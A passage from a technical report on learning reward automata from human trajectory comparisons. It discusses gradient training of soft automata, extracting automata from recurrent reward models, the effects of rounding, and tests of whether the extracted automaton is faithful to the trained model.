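Long memories are especially hard to learn. Suppose two states differ only in the reward a treasure will give 40 steps later, and at each step the soft automaton switches between them by mistake with probability 0.1. Each step back from the treasure multiplies the difference between the states' values by 0.8, so about 0.01% of it remains at the start. If the chance of a mistake is 0.01, about 45% remains. The transitions therefore have to be nearly deterministic before the model can learn which information to remember.

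Gradient descent, however, barely changes transitions that are nearly certain. With two possible next states, the softmax multiplies the gradient by T(1 − T)/τ, where T is the transition's probability and τ is the temperature. With τ = 1, this factor is 0.25 when T is 0.5 and about 0.01 when T is 0.99. Lowering the temperature too early makes these transitions even harder to change. If the two entries of θ differ by 5, halving τ from 1 to 0.5 divides the factor by more than 70. In the limit, where every probability is 0 or 1, the gradient for the transitions is zero whether the table is good or bad. Gradient descent would therefore get stuck at the treasure automaton, just as a discrete search did.

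The starting values can also prevent learning. Suppose a three-state automaton starts with equal transition probabilities and the same rewards in every state. The two non-starting states then receive identical updates and stay identical, so the model behaves as if it had only two states. Adding small random differences to the initial θ and rewards fixes this. (The softmax models of Papazov and colleagues started with all their states interchangeable, so rounding errors presumably separated the states.) But random starts lead to different solutions, which is another reason to train several times.

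Even with random starts, learning the transitions depends on the rewards, and vice versa. If we ignore the rewards for the key, the difference in expected return between "k t" and "t k" is P × g, where P is the probability that picking up the key moves the automaton to q1, and g is the treasure's reward in q1 minus its reward in q0. The gradient for P is proportional to g, and the gradient for g is proportional to P, so if both start near zero, both grow slowly at first. Refitting the rewards by convex optimization after every few transition updates would avoid part of this delay, but it couldn't help if P were exactly zero.

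The analyst still has to choose the number of states. In a test with a 20-state target, DeepDFA worked best when it started with at least 70 states, and its final automata still had close to the right number. Reaching that number relied on merging states with identical behaviour, which is common when the only outputs are accept and reject. Fitted rewards almost never match exactly, so the same algorithm would merge almost nothing. The analyst would instead have to merge states whose rewards are close, refit the rewards, and check whether the penalised likelihood improves.

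The amount of data could also be a problem. Umili and Capobianco used about 2,700 labelled strings for one five-state Tomita language. A correct label carries up to one bit, so at the earlier figure of a sixth of a bit per answer, the same information would take roughly 16,000 answers. Few studies collect that many answers from people, but the real requirement could be much lower, because Umili and Capobianco didn't look for the smallest sufficient data set.

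These difficulties make gradient descent hard to recommend for automata small enough for an exhaustive search. It is more attractive with ten or more states, where there are far too many tables to try. In that range, it seems sensible to train several soft automata, round each one, refit its rewards, and use the results as starting tables for the alternating search. The search can then correct individual transitions that gradient descent set incorrectly.

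*RLAF* suggests a way to test this without human participants. It uses a known automaton to score and rank trajectories. The score is the number of subtasks completed in order, minus a weighted distance to the next subgoal. If the weight is zero, the score is the return of a reward automaton that gives a reward of 1 for each subtask.

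## Can a recurrent network be trained first and turned into an automaton afterwards?

A soft automaton is hard to train partly because its belief vector can only contain the probabilities of a few states. A recurrent neural network also reads a sequence one step at a time and updates a vector, called the hidden state, but its entries don't have to be probabilities. This can make training easier, as it did in the decimal arithmetic experiments of Papazov and colleagues. An analyst could therefore train a recurrent reward model on comparisons first, then replace its continuous hidden state with a finite set of automaton states.

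Researchers have published work on both stages, but no one appears to have combined them for a reward model trained on comparisons. Early and colleagues trained recurrent reward models and inspected their hidden states without extracting automata. Most extraction work starts from networks that accept or reject strings.

### A reward model with a hidden state

In the model of Early and colleagues, each step of a trajectory updates a hidden state h, and the reward depends on h as well as on the environment state s and the action a:

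hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ) and G = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁).

The hidden state h can represent something that the person sees but the environment state leaves out, such as a key, or something in the person's mind. It never affects what happens in the environment. If h had finitely many values and the inputs were labels, the model would be a reward automaton.

They learned δ and R together using long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which are recurrent networks with gates that control what enters and leaves memory. Training minimised the squared error in the predicted returns. They compared three designs:

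- The final-state LSTM predicts the return from the last hidden state alone. It has no step rewards, so they used the change in predicted return from one step to the next.
- The stepwise LSTM predicts a reward from the hidden state at every step and adds up the rewards.
- The skip-connection LSTM does the same, but the part that predicts the reward also receives the features of the current step directly.

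The stepwise LSTM resembles a Moore machine because its hidden state has to contain everything that affects the reward, including what just happened. With the skip connection, the hidden state only needs to store the past, as in a Mealy machine. In the key-and-treasure example, this reduces the memory conditions from three to two.

### Five tasks that need memory

The first four tasks take place on a plane, and the network sees only the agent's position. The last column shows how many automaton states each task's memory would need. This number follows from the task's definition.

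| Task | Reward | Automaton states |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | The treasure zone costs 1 per step for the first 50 steps and pays 1 per step afterwards | 51 |
| Moving | A treasure zone that slides left and right pays 1 per step | 80 |
| Key | The treasure zone pays 1 per step once the agent has the key | 2 |
| Charger | The treasure zone pays the agent's charge, which rises by 0.02 per step in a charging zone, up to 1 | 51 |
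| Lunar Lander | The lander must spend 50 steps on a pad, then take off and hover | 51 |

Only Key has a small automaton. (Lunar Lander also rewards slow, stable flight by a continuous amount, which a finite set of labels could only approximate.)

For each of the first four tasks, Early and colleagues used 5,000 trajectories of 100 random actions. For Lunar Lander, they used 9,762 from agents trained on the true reward. A program labelled each trajectory with its exact return.

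The researchers also selected trajectories to get a mix of outcomes. In the Key data, half of the trajectories reach the treasure with the key, a quarter collect the key but never reach the treasure afterwards, and a quarter never collect the key. This selection used the information that the network was supposed to discover, so an analyst who doesn't know what matters to people couldn't select trajectories this way.

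### How well the networks predicted returns and rewards

The table gives the mean squared error in the return, including for a network without memory.

| Model | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 130.8 | 22.2 | 7.76 | 7.78 | 2.30 |
| Final-state LSTM | 3.15 | 13.0 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Stepwise LSTM | 7.31 | 11.1 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 1.22 |
| Skip-connection LSTM | 0.61 | 5.31 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

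An error of 0.39 on Key means that predictions are typically off by about 0.6, which is less than the reward for one step in the treasure zone. The Lunar Lander results use returns divided by 100 and include only the best five of ten training runs. Many of the other runs got stuck at an error of about 2.1, little better than the network without memory, and tended to predict many negative rewards, which the task never gives.

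Comparing the LSTMs with the network without memory is a useful check before extracting an automaton. If a recurrent network predicts held-out answers no better than a memoryless one, there is probably little reason to look for an automaton with more than one state.

Accurate return predictions didn't guarantee accurate step rewards. On Timer, the final-state LSTM had a mean squared error of 101.8 per step, compared with 0.22 for the network without memory. The skip-connection LSTM had the lowest reward error on every task, with 0.073 on Timer, 0.026 on Moving and 0.001 on both Key and Charger. If its errors on Timer were independent from step to step, 100 steps would give a return error of 7.3, but the actual figure is 0.61. Many of the errors must cancel, because training corrects only the total. On Moving, the errors reinforce each other, giving a return error of 5.3, compared with 2.6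 if they were independent.

Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards, with the network's hidden state as an extra input. Agents using the skip-connection LSTM did best. On Timer and Lunar Lander, they outperformed agents that had the true reward and the true hidden information. They were also the only agents trained on a learned reward that reliably learned to hover in Lunar Lander.

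The researchers also swapped return labels between trajectories in the first four tasks. The skip-connection LSTM did better than the memoryless network trained on correct labels until they swapped at least 30% of the LSTM's labels, except for its step rewards on Timer. This is encouraging, though swapping labels only roughly imitates human mistakes.

### What the hidden states looked like

Early and colleagues limited the hidden state to two numbers so that they could plot it. On the Key task, the skip-connection LSTM's hidden states formed separate regions for "no key" and "key held". Each region was further divided according to which of two zones the agent started in, and the hidden state jumped again when an agent with the key entered the treasure zone. Simple clustering would therefore probably find more than two groups, although the task needs only two.

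On Timer, the hidden states lay along a curve that represented time, with a sparse stretch around step 50, where the reward changes sign. On Charger, the hidden state tracked the level of charge. Someone could divide such a curve into five pieces or fifty, and the plot alone wouldn't show which number was right. Two pieces would separate negative rewards from positive ones on Timer, but an automaton with only two states can't count the 50 steps before the change.

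These plots show the best of ten training runs for each task. An LSTM carries a second vector, the cell state, from one step to the next, so an extraction method would have to use both vectors, not just the two numbers in the plots.

### Training on comparisons instead

The same networks could train on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, though Early and colleagues point out that pairwise rankings would also require collecting data differently.

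Comparisons would give less information than labels about the size of the rewards. A label of 30 on a Key trajectory means that the agent earned the treasure reward for 30 steps. If people compare that trajectory with one that has a return of 20, the model with β = 1 predicts the answer with over 99.99% confidence, which leaves almost no gradient for learning whether the difference should be 10 or 15.

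In a random sample of pairs from the Key data, about a quarter have two returns of 0, so the preference between them is random. In about half, only one trajectory earns anything. A network could order all of these correctly by giving a single reward when an agent with the key first enters the treasure zone. It can learn that staying in the zone keeps earning reward only from the remaining quarter, where both trajectories earn something, and those pairs help mainly when the two returns are close.

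*Preference Transformer* (2023) provides some evidence that models with memory can learn from real people's comparisons. It trained a transformer for navigation, locomotion and robot manipulation tasks. A transformer looks back over the earlier steps instead of carrying a hidden state forward. The model predicts choices from a weighted sum of rewards, with a weight for each step of the segment. A reward automaton gives every step the same weight, so it would have to absorb the weights into its rewards.

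*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes how to convert a one-layer transformer into a recurrent network that produces the same output. The recurrent network keeps two running totals, one for the numerator and one for the denominator of the fraction that attention computes. Spectral learning then approximates the network with a weighted automaton, which can be in several states at once with different weights. Such an automaton is harder to read than a reward automaton. *SMT-Based Active Learning of Weighted Automata* (2026) also notes that two weighted automata can compute the same function, both be as small as possible, and still have different transitions, so a reader couldn't treat the transitions as the only possible explanation.

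### Clustering the hidden states

The oldest extraction method groups similar hidden states. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) traces it to work by Giles and colleagues in 1991 and 1992. An analyst runs the network over many sequences, records the hidden state after every step, and divides the recorded vectors into k clusters, each of which becomes an automaton state. For each cluster and label, the next state is the cluster that contains most of the hidden states that follow. In a reward model, the reward for each transition could be the average reward the network gives for it.

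*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that if two sequences lead to exactly the same hidden vector, adding the same symbol to both leads to the same vector again, so the two sequences can share an automaton state. Sequences whose vectors are merely close may not be able to share one, because a small difference can grow later. The analyst also has to choose k beforehand.

Cutting every dimension of the hidden state into intervals avoids choosing k, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 50 dimensions and two intervals each, there are 2⁵⁰ regions, or about 10¹⁵. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried this and often got automata with over 60,000 states that were still incomplete after 1,000 seconds.

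Another option is to train the network in a way that makes extraction easier. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* changes both the network and its training to simplify the later clustering. The result is a transducer, an automaton that outputs symbols as it reads, so it is closer to a reward automaton than an accept/reject automaton is. However, the training data are pairs of input and output strings, and trajectory comparisons don't show the output at any step.

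### Merging beginnings with similar hidden states

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, start from a prefix tree, as Rahmani and Fu do, and use the network to decide which states to merge. Two prefixes can share a state if the network accepts both or rejects both and their hidden vectors point in nearly the same direction. A standard algorithm then removes redundant states. This method doesn't need the number of states in advance.

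Tests of the extraction method used the seven Tomita languages. Each network had trained on 100,000 strings of 100 symbols, with an accept/reject label after every symbol, while the extraction used only 300 strings of 10 symbols. The method found the right automaton for six languages every time. For the seventh, it found the right one in three of five trials, and its accuracy averaged 99.6%. Clustering with k = 20 also succeeded on the first six languages but reached only 57% accuracy on the seventh.

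Training for longer made extraction easier. For one language, a network trained for 2 passes through the data and another trained for 20 both classified every test string correctly, but extracting an automaton from the second took much less data. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest that further training brings together hidden states that represent the same automaton state. An analyst who plans to extract an automaton might therefore continue training after the predictions stop improving, though this could cause overfitting if the human answers are noisy.

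Merrill and Tsilivis used simple recurrent networks and warn that LSTMs may be less suitable. LSTMs can count, which takes more memory than any finite automaton has, so an automaton made from an LSTM may only approximate the network.

### Using the network as a teacher

Weiss and colleagues use the trained network to answer queries for L*, a classic algorithm for learning automata. Like REMAP, L* uses queries about particular strings and then queries about whether a proposed automaton is correct. Running the network answers the queries about strings, but no one can check a proposed automaton on every string, because there are infinitely many.

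To check a proposed automaton, the method divides the network's hidden states into regions, starting with a single region for all of them. It treats the regions as the states of a second automaton and explores the two automata side by side. If they disagree on a string, the network's output for that string shows which one is wrong. The method then either gives L* the string as a counterexample, if the proposed automaton is wrong, or splits the region that caused the mistake.

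This method recovered exactly the right automaton within 30 seconds per network in 36 of 54 tests on random languages. For networks trained on balanced brackets, the extracted automata handled brackets nested up to 8 deep. Automata extracted using random strings instead of the side-by-side search handled only 2 or 3 levels.

The search also exposed faults in the networks. One network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, but the search found an unbalanced string that it accepted. A network trained to recognise simple email addresses scored 100% on its test set and still accepted "25.net". Finding such mistakes in a reward model before an agent can exploit them might be worth the effort even if the extraction never finishes. It does tend to fail on such networks, because L* adds states to explain every mistake. (In the DeepDFA experiments, extraction from another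 kind of network also produced hundreds of unnecessary states.)

### Extraction with numerical outputs

In *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019) extend the approach to networks that output probabilities for the next symbol. Like Murjani and Patel, they treat two numbers as equal if their difference is within a tolerance. They say the algorithm works for any deterministic weighted automaton, so an analyst could apply it to rewards.

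Suppose a recurrent network trained on the key-and-treasure example gives these rewards for one more label after three beginnings:

| Beginning | Reward for k | Reward for t | Reward for n |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| k | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| k n | −0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, "k" and "k n" can share a state, but the empty beginning can't join them because its reward for t differs from theirs by about 0.9. People can't reliably give numerical rewards like these, but a network can compute any number of them consistently.

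When rewards only have to match within a tolerance, 0 can match 0.08 and 0.08 can match 0.16, even though 0 and 0.16 don't match. The algorithm therefore has to split groups until every pair within a group matches, and split them further if the same label leads from one group to several.

Weiss and colleagues recovered the exact structure of three test automata with 4, 5 and 9 states, in 15 to 73 seconds. On seven of ten harder benchmarks, which included language, software and biology data, the method stopped close to its limit of 5,000 states, and the automaton's most likely next symbol differed from the network's 8% to 65% of the time. A simple table based on the last few symbols did better on six of those seven. Extraction seems to work well only when the network has learned to behave like a small automaton.

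### Why rewards are harder than yes or no

An accept/reject automaton only has to classify each string correctly. If a network accepts two strings with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.93, merging their states doesn't change whether they are accepted. Small errors in rewards, however, add up over a trajectory. Suppose a network gives a reward of 0.02 per step in one region of its hidden space and −0.02 in another, and the extraction merges the two regions into one state with a reward of 0. Two 50-step trajectories that stay in different regions have returns of 1 and −1 under the network, but both have a return of 0 under the automaton. With β = 1, the network predicts that 88% of people would prefer the first, and the automaton predicts 50%.

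A tolerance can also hide differences that matter. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* describes a mining task that gives a reward of 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. With a tolerance of 0.1, an extraction would treat the two rewards as equal. Reducing the tolerance distinguishes them but also turns more of the network's small errors into extra states.

Extra states can appear even if the network predicts every comparison perfectly. Suppose people compare only trajectories of equal length, and the network adds 0.2 to the reward on odd steps and subtracts 0.2 on even steps. This changes both trajectories' totals by the same amount, so the comparisons would not correct the pattern. An extraction that matches step rewards would then need two copies of every state, one for odd steps and one for even steps. The cancelling errors on Timer suggest that something like this could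 easily happen in practice. Comparing what two endings of equal length earn after the same beginning, as in the earlier test for separating states, avoids these extra copies because the pattern cancels.

Errors in the state are worse than errors in the reward, since they persist. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a related problem, in which the hidden state belongs to the environment and a learned model estimates it. They prove that the average error in the estimate stays bounded if the system forgets its past quickly enough. Their condition is

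(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1,

where κ_P is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from any two states, and κ_Φ is the corresponding overlap for observations. Both lie between 0 and 1.

The key-and-treasure automaton fails a condition of this kind. The label n leaves both q0 and q1 unchanged, so the overlap κ_P is 0 and the condition's left side is at least 1. When an automaton stores a fact indefinitely, any mistake about that fact also persists. In Zolnouri and Cayci's bound for Bradley-Terry rewards, more comparisons reduce the sampling error but not the error from the hidden-state model.

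### Getting from positions to labels

The networks that Early and colleagues trained take positions as input, but an ordinary automaton needs a finite set of labels. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) extract lattice automata, which can handle very large or infinite sets of inputs, such as vectors of real numbers. They compare their algorithm with existing methods on networks trained on the Tomita languages, so how useful it is for rewards is unknown. If labels are available, it is simpler to train the recurrent network on them from the start.

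The analyst can also refit the rewards to the original comparisons, using a convex fit to find the best rewards for the extracted transition table. This removes the errors that come from averaging within a cluster. The analyst can then merge states with similar rewards and start the alternating search from the resulting table, as with a rounded soft automaton.

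## Does the final automaton compute what the trained model computed?

Rounding turns a soft automaton into an ordinary one by keeping only the most probable entry in each row, but this can remove what the model learned. Rounding seems easier than extracting an automaton from a recurrent network, which also requires defining the states.

### A soft automaton that counts

A simple example is a soft automaton with two states, q0 and q1, and two labels, c for charging a battery and t for reaching the treasure. Reading c in q0 moves it to q1 with probability 0.1, and nothing else changes the state. Reading t in q1 gives a reward of 10, and all other rewards are 0. Starting from q0, the belief in q1 after n charges is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

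| Charges before the treasure | Belief in q1 | Return of the soft automaton | Return after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 4.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 8.8 | 0 |

Suppose people compare two trajectories. The first has ten charges and then the treasure, and the second has five charges, the treasure and five more charges. Their expected returns are 6.5 and 4.1, so with β = 1 the soft automaton predicts that 92% of people prefer the first. If people value the treasure more when the battery is fuller, this model can fit their answers very well.

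In the row for c, staying in q0 has probability 0.9, so the rounded automaton never leaves q0. The two trajectories contain the same labels in a different order, so their count vectors are now equal and the prediction is 50% however the rewards are refitted.

With two states, the belief vector here amounts to one real number, which can take a new value after every charge, whereas an ordinary two-state automaton can only be in one state or the other. An ordinary automaton would need eleven states to give the same returns for every sequence with up to ten charges. The training loss measures how well the model predicts answers using the belief vector, so a low loss is weak evidence of how the rounded automaton behaves.

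### Why confident rows are not enough

Making the rows more certain doesn't rule this out. If each charge moves the automaton to q1 with probability 0.001, the row is 99.9% certain, but the belief in q1 still reaches 0.63 after a thousand charges, whereas it stays at zero if the row is rounded.

*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. A logic gate network is built from units that each apply one logical operation, such as AND or OR, to two inputs. During training, each unit outputs a weighted mixture of the possible operations. Afterwards it keeps only the most probable one, just as rounding does with a row of transitions. In Gerlach's proof, a thousand units might each output 1 with probability 0.01, so that their outputs add up to 10, the best possible prediction. Rounding then sets every output to 0. Adding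 more units moves each unit's probabilities closer to 0 or 1, but the error from rounding stays the same.

For an automaton, certainty has to be judged against the length of the trajectories. Let ε be the largest probability that any row gives to entries other than its most probable one. Treat the soft automaton as moving at random. After t steps, it is still on the rounded automaton's path with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵗ. The reward at step t depends on the state after t − 1 steps, so if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two expected rewards at that step differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. Adding up the steps gives

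|difference in return| ≤ Σₜ [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹] ≤ ε T(T − 1)/2,

where T is the length of the trajectory. With ε = 0.01, the first bound is 0.44 for ten steps and 10.5 for fifty. An automaton reaches it if it leaks 1% per step from a state that always pays 1 into one that it can't leave and that always pays 0. To guarantee an error below 0.1 over fifty steps, ε would have to be about 0.00008. Real errors will usually be smaller, since many wrong transitions cost less than this or correct themselves.

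### When refitting or merging helps

Rounding often changes only the size of an effect, and refitting the rewards then corrects the size. Suppose the key moves the key-and-treasure automaton to q1 with probability 0.6, and training has compensated by making the treasure worth 1.66 more with the key than without it. The expected gap between "k t" and "t k" is 0.6 × 1.66, or about 0.99, which gives the correct prediction of 73%. Rounding raises the 0.6 to 1, so the gap becomes 1.66 and the prediction rises to 84%. Refitting the rewards to the original comparisons, which is a convex problem, lowers the gap to 0.99 and restores the prediction to 73%.

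*Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) points out that logic gate networks cannot be retrained after rounding, because their gates contain no numbers to adjust. Neural architecture search methods usually retrain after rounding, which reduces the loss. Retraining an automaton's reward values can help in the same way, provided that the rounded table still separates the trajectories that people compared.

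Rounding can also change what the automaton computes when duplicate states split the probability of a single outcome. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) gives a similar example for logic gates, a unit with weight 0.4 on "copy the first input", 0.3 on "copy the second input" and 0.3 on OR. Its outputs for the four possible pairs of inputs are 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, which is closest to OR, but rounding picks "copy the first input". A soft automaton might respond to the key by staying in q0 with probability 0.4 and moving to each of two identical "key held" states with probability 0.3. The probability of holding the key is then 0.6, but rounding picks q0, where the key is not held.

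DeepDFA merges equivalent states only after rounding, which is too late here. Merging states with nearly equal rows and rewards before rounding would add their probabilities and give the right answer. This seems worth doing whenever training starts with many more states than the task needs.

### What DeepDFA measured

The DeepDFA experiments, which used accept/reject labels, measure most directly how rounding changes an automaton. Umili and colleagues report that the soft and rounded versions began to match at a temperature of about 0.8, but this is a single observation, and they give no curve of accuracy against temperature. The value also depends on their training setup, because the transition probabilities depend only on θ/τ, and doubling both θ and τ leaves the automaton unchanged.

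Their results for individual models are more informative. They trained models with 10, 30 and 100 states on each of the seven Tomita languages. With correct labels, rounding left the average training accuracy at 100% in 18 of the 21 combinations. These are the largest losses with correct labels and with 1% of labels flipped:

| Language and model size | Labels | Soft, training accuracy | Rounded, training accuracy | Rounded, test accuracy |
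|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 3, 100 states | correct | 99.3% | 90.4% | 100% |
| Tomita 7, 30 states | correct | 100% | 96.4% | 100% |
| Tomita 2, 100 states | 1% flipped | 97.1% | 83.3% | 85% |
| Tomita 1, 100 states | 1% flipped | 99.0% | 93.9% | 97% |

Three of the four cases involve the largest model, which can spread probability over the most states. Umili and colleagues report a worst loss of 2 percentage points on random automata with correct labels.

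With ten states, an earlier network without a temperature lost 11 to 15 points of training accuracy on three of the seven languages, while DeepDFA with ten states lost none on any of them. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the temperature may not explain the whole difference.

These figures probably make rounding look safer than it would be for rewards. After fifty steps, the automaton that leaks 1% per step is still on the rounded automaton's path with probability at least 0.605. If every state clearly accepts or clearly rejects, the output stays on the same side of 50%, so the two versions classify every fifty-step string alike. Their returns could still differ by 10.5, because errors in rewards add up over the steps.

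### Sharpening the rows during training

Lowering the temperature during training makes some of the damage appear while training can still adjust the model. In the counting example, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the probability of leaving q0 from 0.1 to 0.012, and the belief in q1 after ten charges falls from 0.65 to 0.12. The predictions get worse and the loss rises, so gradient descent can move toward another solution, but the low temperature also weakens the gradients it needs.

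Kim (2026), in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, measured the effect of temperature in logic gate networks that classified black-and-white images of digits. Training with ordinary mixtures at a temperature of 2 produced a gap of up to 24 percentage points between the soft and rounded networks, which shrank to 0.6 by the end. At temperatures of 1 or below, the gap never exceeded 0.1. Rounding can therefore be harmless without any special remedy, though digits are an easy case. Yousefi and colleagues found a loss of about 3 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and the gap grew with the number of layers. A soft automaton applies its matrices once per label, so a long trajectory resembles a deep network.

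Penalising uncertainty works more directly. Papazov and colleagues used their growing penalty and rounding to obtain the binary arithmetic machines described earlier, as well as machines that provably simulate any Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a general computer. These are the strongest results for rounding so far, but the training data recorded the expert's action at every step. A model that split its probability between two states would often have put some probability on a wrong action and been penalised immediately. Comparisons penalise such a split only when it makes the difference between two totals less accurate, and the counting automaton shows that a split can make that difference more accurate.

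A penalty on each row is also poorly targeted, because a row that the automaton uses fifty times per trajectory has to be much sharper than one it uses once. Gerlach measured the rank correlation between a unit's entropy (how evenly its probability is spread) and the damage from rounding that unit alone. It ranged from 0.02 to 0.45 across layers, where 1 means the two orders match perfectly. A gradient-based estimate of the damage did much better, at 0.58 to 0.99.

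That estimate is unnecessary for automata and could mislead. In the counting example, the gradient predicts that rounding the row for c will lower the return of ten charges and the treasure by 3.9. The true drop is 6.5, because the same row is applied ten times. An automaton with four states and five labels has only 20 rows, so a program can round each one separately, refit the rewards and measure the actual loss.

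### Discrete choices during training

Another remedy is to use the rounded automaton throughout training. In the forward pass, the program takes the most probable entry of every row, runs the resulting ordinary automaton over both trajectories, and computes the loss from its returns. In the backward pass, it computes the gradient as if the automaton were soft. This method, called a straight-through estimator, gives only an approximate gradient, but the loss is computed from the automaton that the analyst will keep.

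Kim compared four versions of this idea on the digit images. The table gives the largest gap during training, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Forward pass | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0.1 | 0.1 | 24 |
| Mixture with random noise | 7 | 17 | 40 |
| Most probable choice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Most probable choice after adding noise | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

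The third row is zero by construction. When the temperature in the backward pass was very low, the fourth method's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 50%, because the gradient kept reinforcing whichever choice the noise had selected. Kim avoided this by keeping that temperature high until the network assigned high probabilities to its choices.

Yousefi and colleagues had earlier cut the gap on CIFAR-10 by 98% by combining noise with discrete choices, and they credited the noise with smoothing the loss. In their tests noise helped even without discrete choices, whereas in Kim's it widened the gap. Discrete choices in the forward pass reduced the gap in both sets of experiments.

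Nobody seems to have tried this on a reward automaton with comparisons, and two difficulties are likely. Changing a transition early in a trajectory can change the automaton's path for all the remaining steps, so the loss may jump. The rewards of a state that the ordinary automaton never enters also receive no gradient, so training has little reason to start using that state. Even a zero gap is not evidence that the automaton is good. In the counting example, the method would give a 50% prediction and a high loss from the start, so the analyst would at least see that two states used in this way are not enough.

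A compromise is to round partway through training and then continue. In Gerlach's experiments on CIFAR-10, a small network that rounded only at the end scored 64.6%. Fixing all the gates at once, two thirds of the way through training, gave 66.4%, and fixing them gradually according to their predicted effect gave 66.3%. Fixing gates when their entropy settled gave 64.1%, no better than rounding at the end. In an automaton, fixing every row at once would leave only the rewards to train, so fixing a few rows at a time and letting the others adjust makes more sense.

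### A final round of search

Even if rounding doesn't worsen the fit, another table might fit better than the rounded one. Gerlach distinguishes the gap between the rounded network and the soft one from the gap between the rounded network and the best discrete network. Without further gradient training, only a search over discrete alternatives can reduce the second gap.

For automata, the alternating search can start from the rounded table and fix an isolated mistake, such as a row that gave the wrong state 0.51 and the right one 0.49.

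The fitting procedure would struggle with the counting example. A two-state automaton that switches state at every charge separates five charges from ten, because five is odd and ten is even, so it fits that comparison. But it also treats six charges like ten. To separate five from ten without cycling, an automaton needs at least seven states, one for each count from zero to five and one for everything above. Splitting one state at a time may bring no improvement until most of those states exist.

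The trained model can compute a return for any label sequence. The search could therefore fit a larger automaton to thousands of these returns, using ordinary linear regression for the rewards, instead of relying on a few hundred human answers. This automaton would also copy the model's mistakes, so the human comparisons are still needed to decide whether the extra states are worth keeping.

### Testing whether the automaton is faithful

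The simplest test is to compare the two models' predictions on pairs of trajectories that neither fit used. The average difference between their predicted probabilities is more informative than the share of pairs on which they favour the same trajectory, because predictions of 51% and 99% count as agreement. But when both models are confident, their probabilities can be almost equal even if their returns differ greatly. If the difference in return between two trajectories is 8 under one model and 12 under the other, both predicted probabilities are over 99.9%. The test also covers only the kinds of pairs in the data.

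Measuring the error in returns avoids the first problem. A constant difference between the final automaton's return and the trained model's cancels in every comparison, so the useful measure is how much this difference varies between trajectories. An average over recorded trajectories can still miss a rare sequence with a huge difference. No published work seems to have measured this error for a soft reward automaton and its rounded version.

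Longer trajectories reveal leaks that don't show up on short ones, but random ones may not be enough. In the DeepDFA results for Tomita 3, the rounded 100-state models classified all 20 test strings correctly, even though these were three times as long as the longest training strings. But the same automata misclassified almost 10% of the training strings and averaged 4.2 states, fewer than the five the language needs. The test strings may not have exposed these errors because Tomita 3 gives nearly all long random strings the same label.

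Papazov and colleagues guard against this by also testing structured inputs. For addition, they use ten random pairs of numbers of a given length and every pair of numbers made of one repeated digit, such as 1111 + 1111. They added the repeated-digit pairs because an earlier network, the Neural GPU, had succeeded on random binary numbers a hundred times longer than its training examples but failed on repeated digits. The equivalent test for a reward automaton would repeat each label, and each short loop of labels, many times between the events that matter.

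On long sequences, the final automaton may be better than the trained model. Suppose the trained model is a soft key-and-treasure automaton that, at each idle step, has a 0.01 probability of leaving the state that records having the key. After a hundred idle steps it gives only 37% of the treasure's reward, while the final, rounded automaton gives all of it. The rounded automaton's output differs from the trained model's here, but is probably closer to what people meant. When the two disagree, new human answers are needed to show which is right.

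The remaining test is to train one agent on each reward and score both agents under both rewards. This is closest to how people would use the automaton, and an agent that maximises a reward tends to find the places where the reward is wrong. With the soft and argmax trees described earlier, such tests found small differences on the digit grids and larger ones on Atari. In the counting example, the agent with the soft reward would learn to charge before seeking the treasure, while the other agent would have nothing to learn from. But training is slow and depends on luck, and different rewards can produce the same behaviour. If both agents fetch the key right away, the test doesn't show what the automata do when an agent reaches the treasure first.

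### An exact check for two ordinary automata

If both automata are deterministic, a program can find the largest difference in return over all label sequences of a given length. Murjani and Patel run two machines side by side and look for a reachable pair of states where their outputs differ. To compare returns, the program must also compute how large the sum of those differences can get.

Let one automaton have transitions δ and rewards w, and the other δ′ and w′. Let hiₖ(q, q′) be the most by which the second can out-earn the first over the next k labels, starting from the pair (q, q′). Then hi₀ = 0 for every pair, and

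hiₖ(q, q′) = maxₐ { w′(a)[q′] − w(a)[q] + hiₖ₋₁(δ(q, a), δ′(q′, a)) }.

This works because, after the first label, the rest of the difference depends only on the new pair of states and the remaining labels. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives loₖ, the lowest possible difference. For trajectories of length T, the largest error in a return is the larger of hi_T and −lo_T, both evaluated at the starting pair.

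As an example, let the first automaton be the usual key-and-treasure automaton. The second is the same except that n moves it from q1 back to q0, so that it forgets the key whenever nothing happens. It never earns more than the first, so hi is always 0. The values of lo are:

| State of the first, state of the second | 1 step left | 2 steps left | 3 steps left | 10 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
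| q1, q0 (only the first has the key) | −1 | −2 | −3 | −10 |
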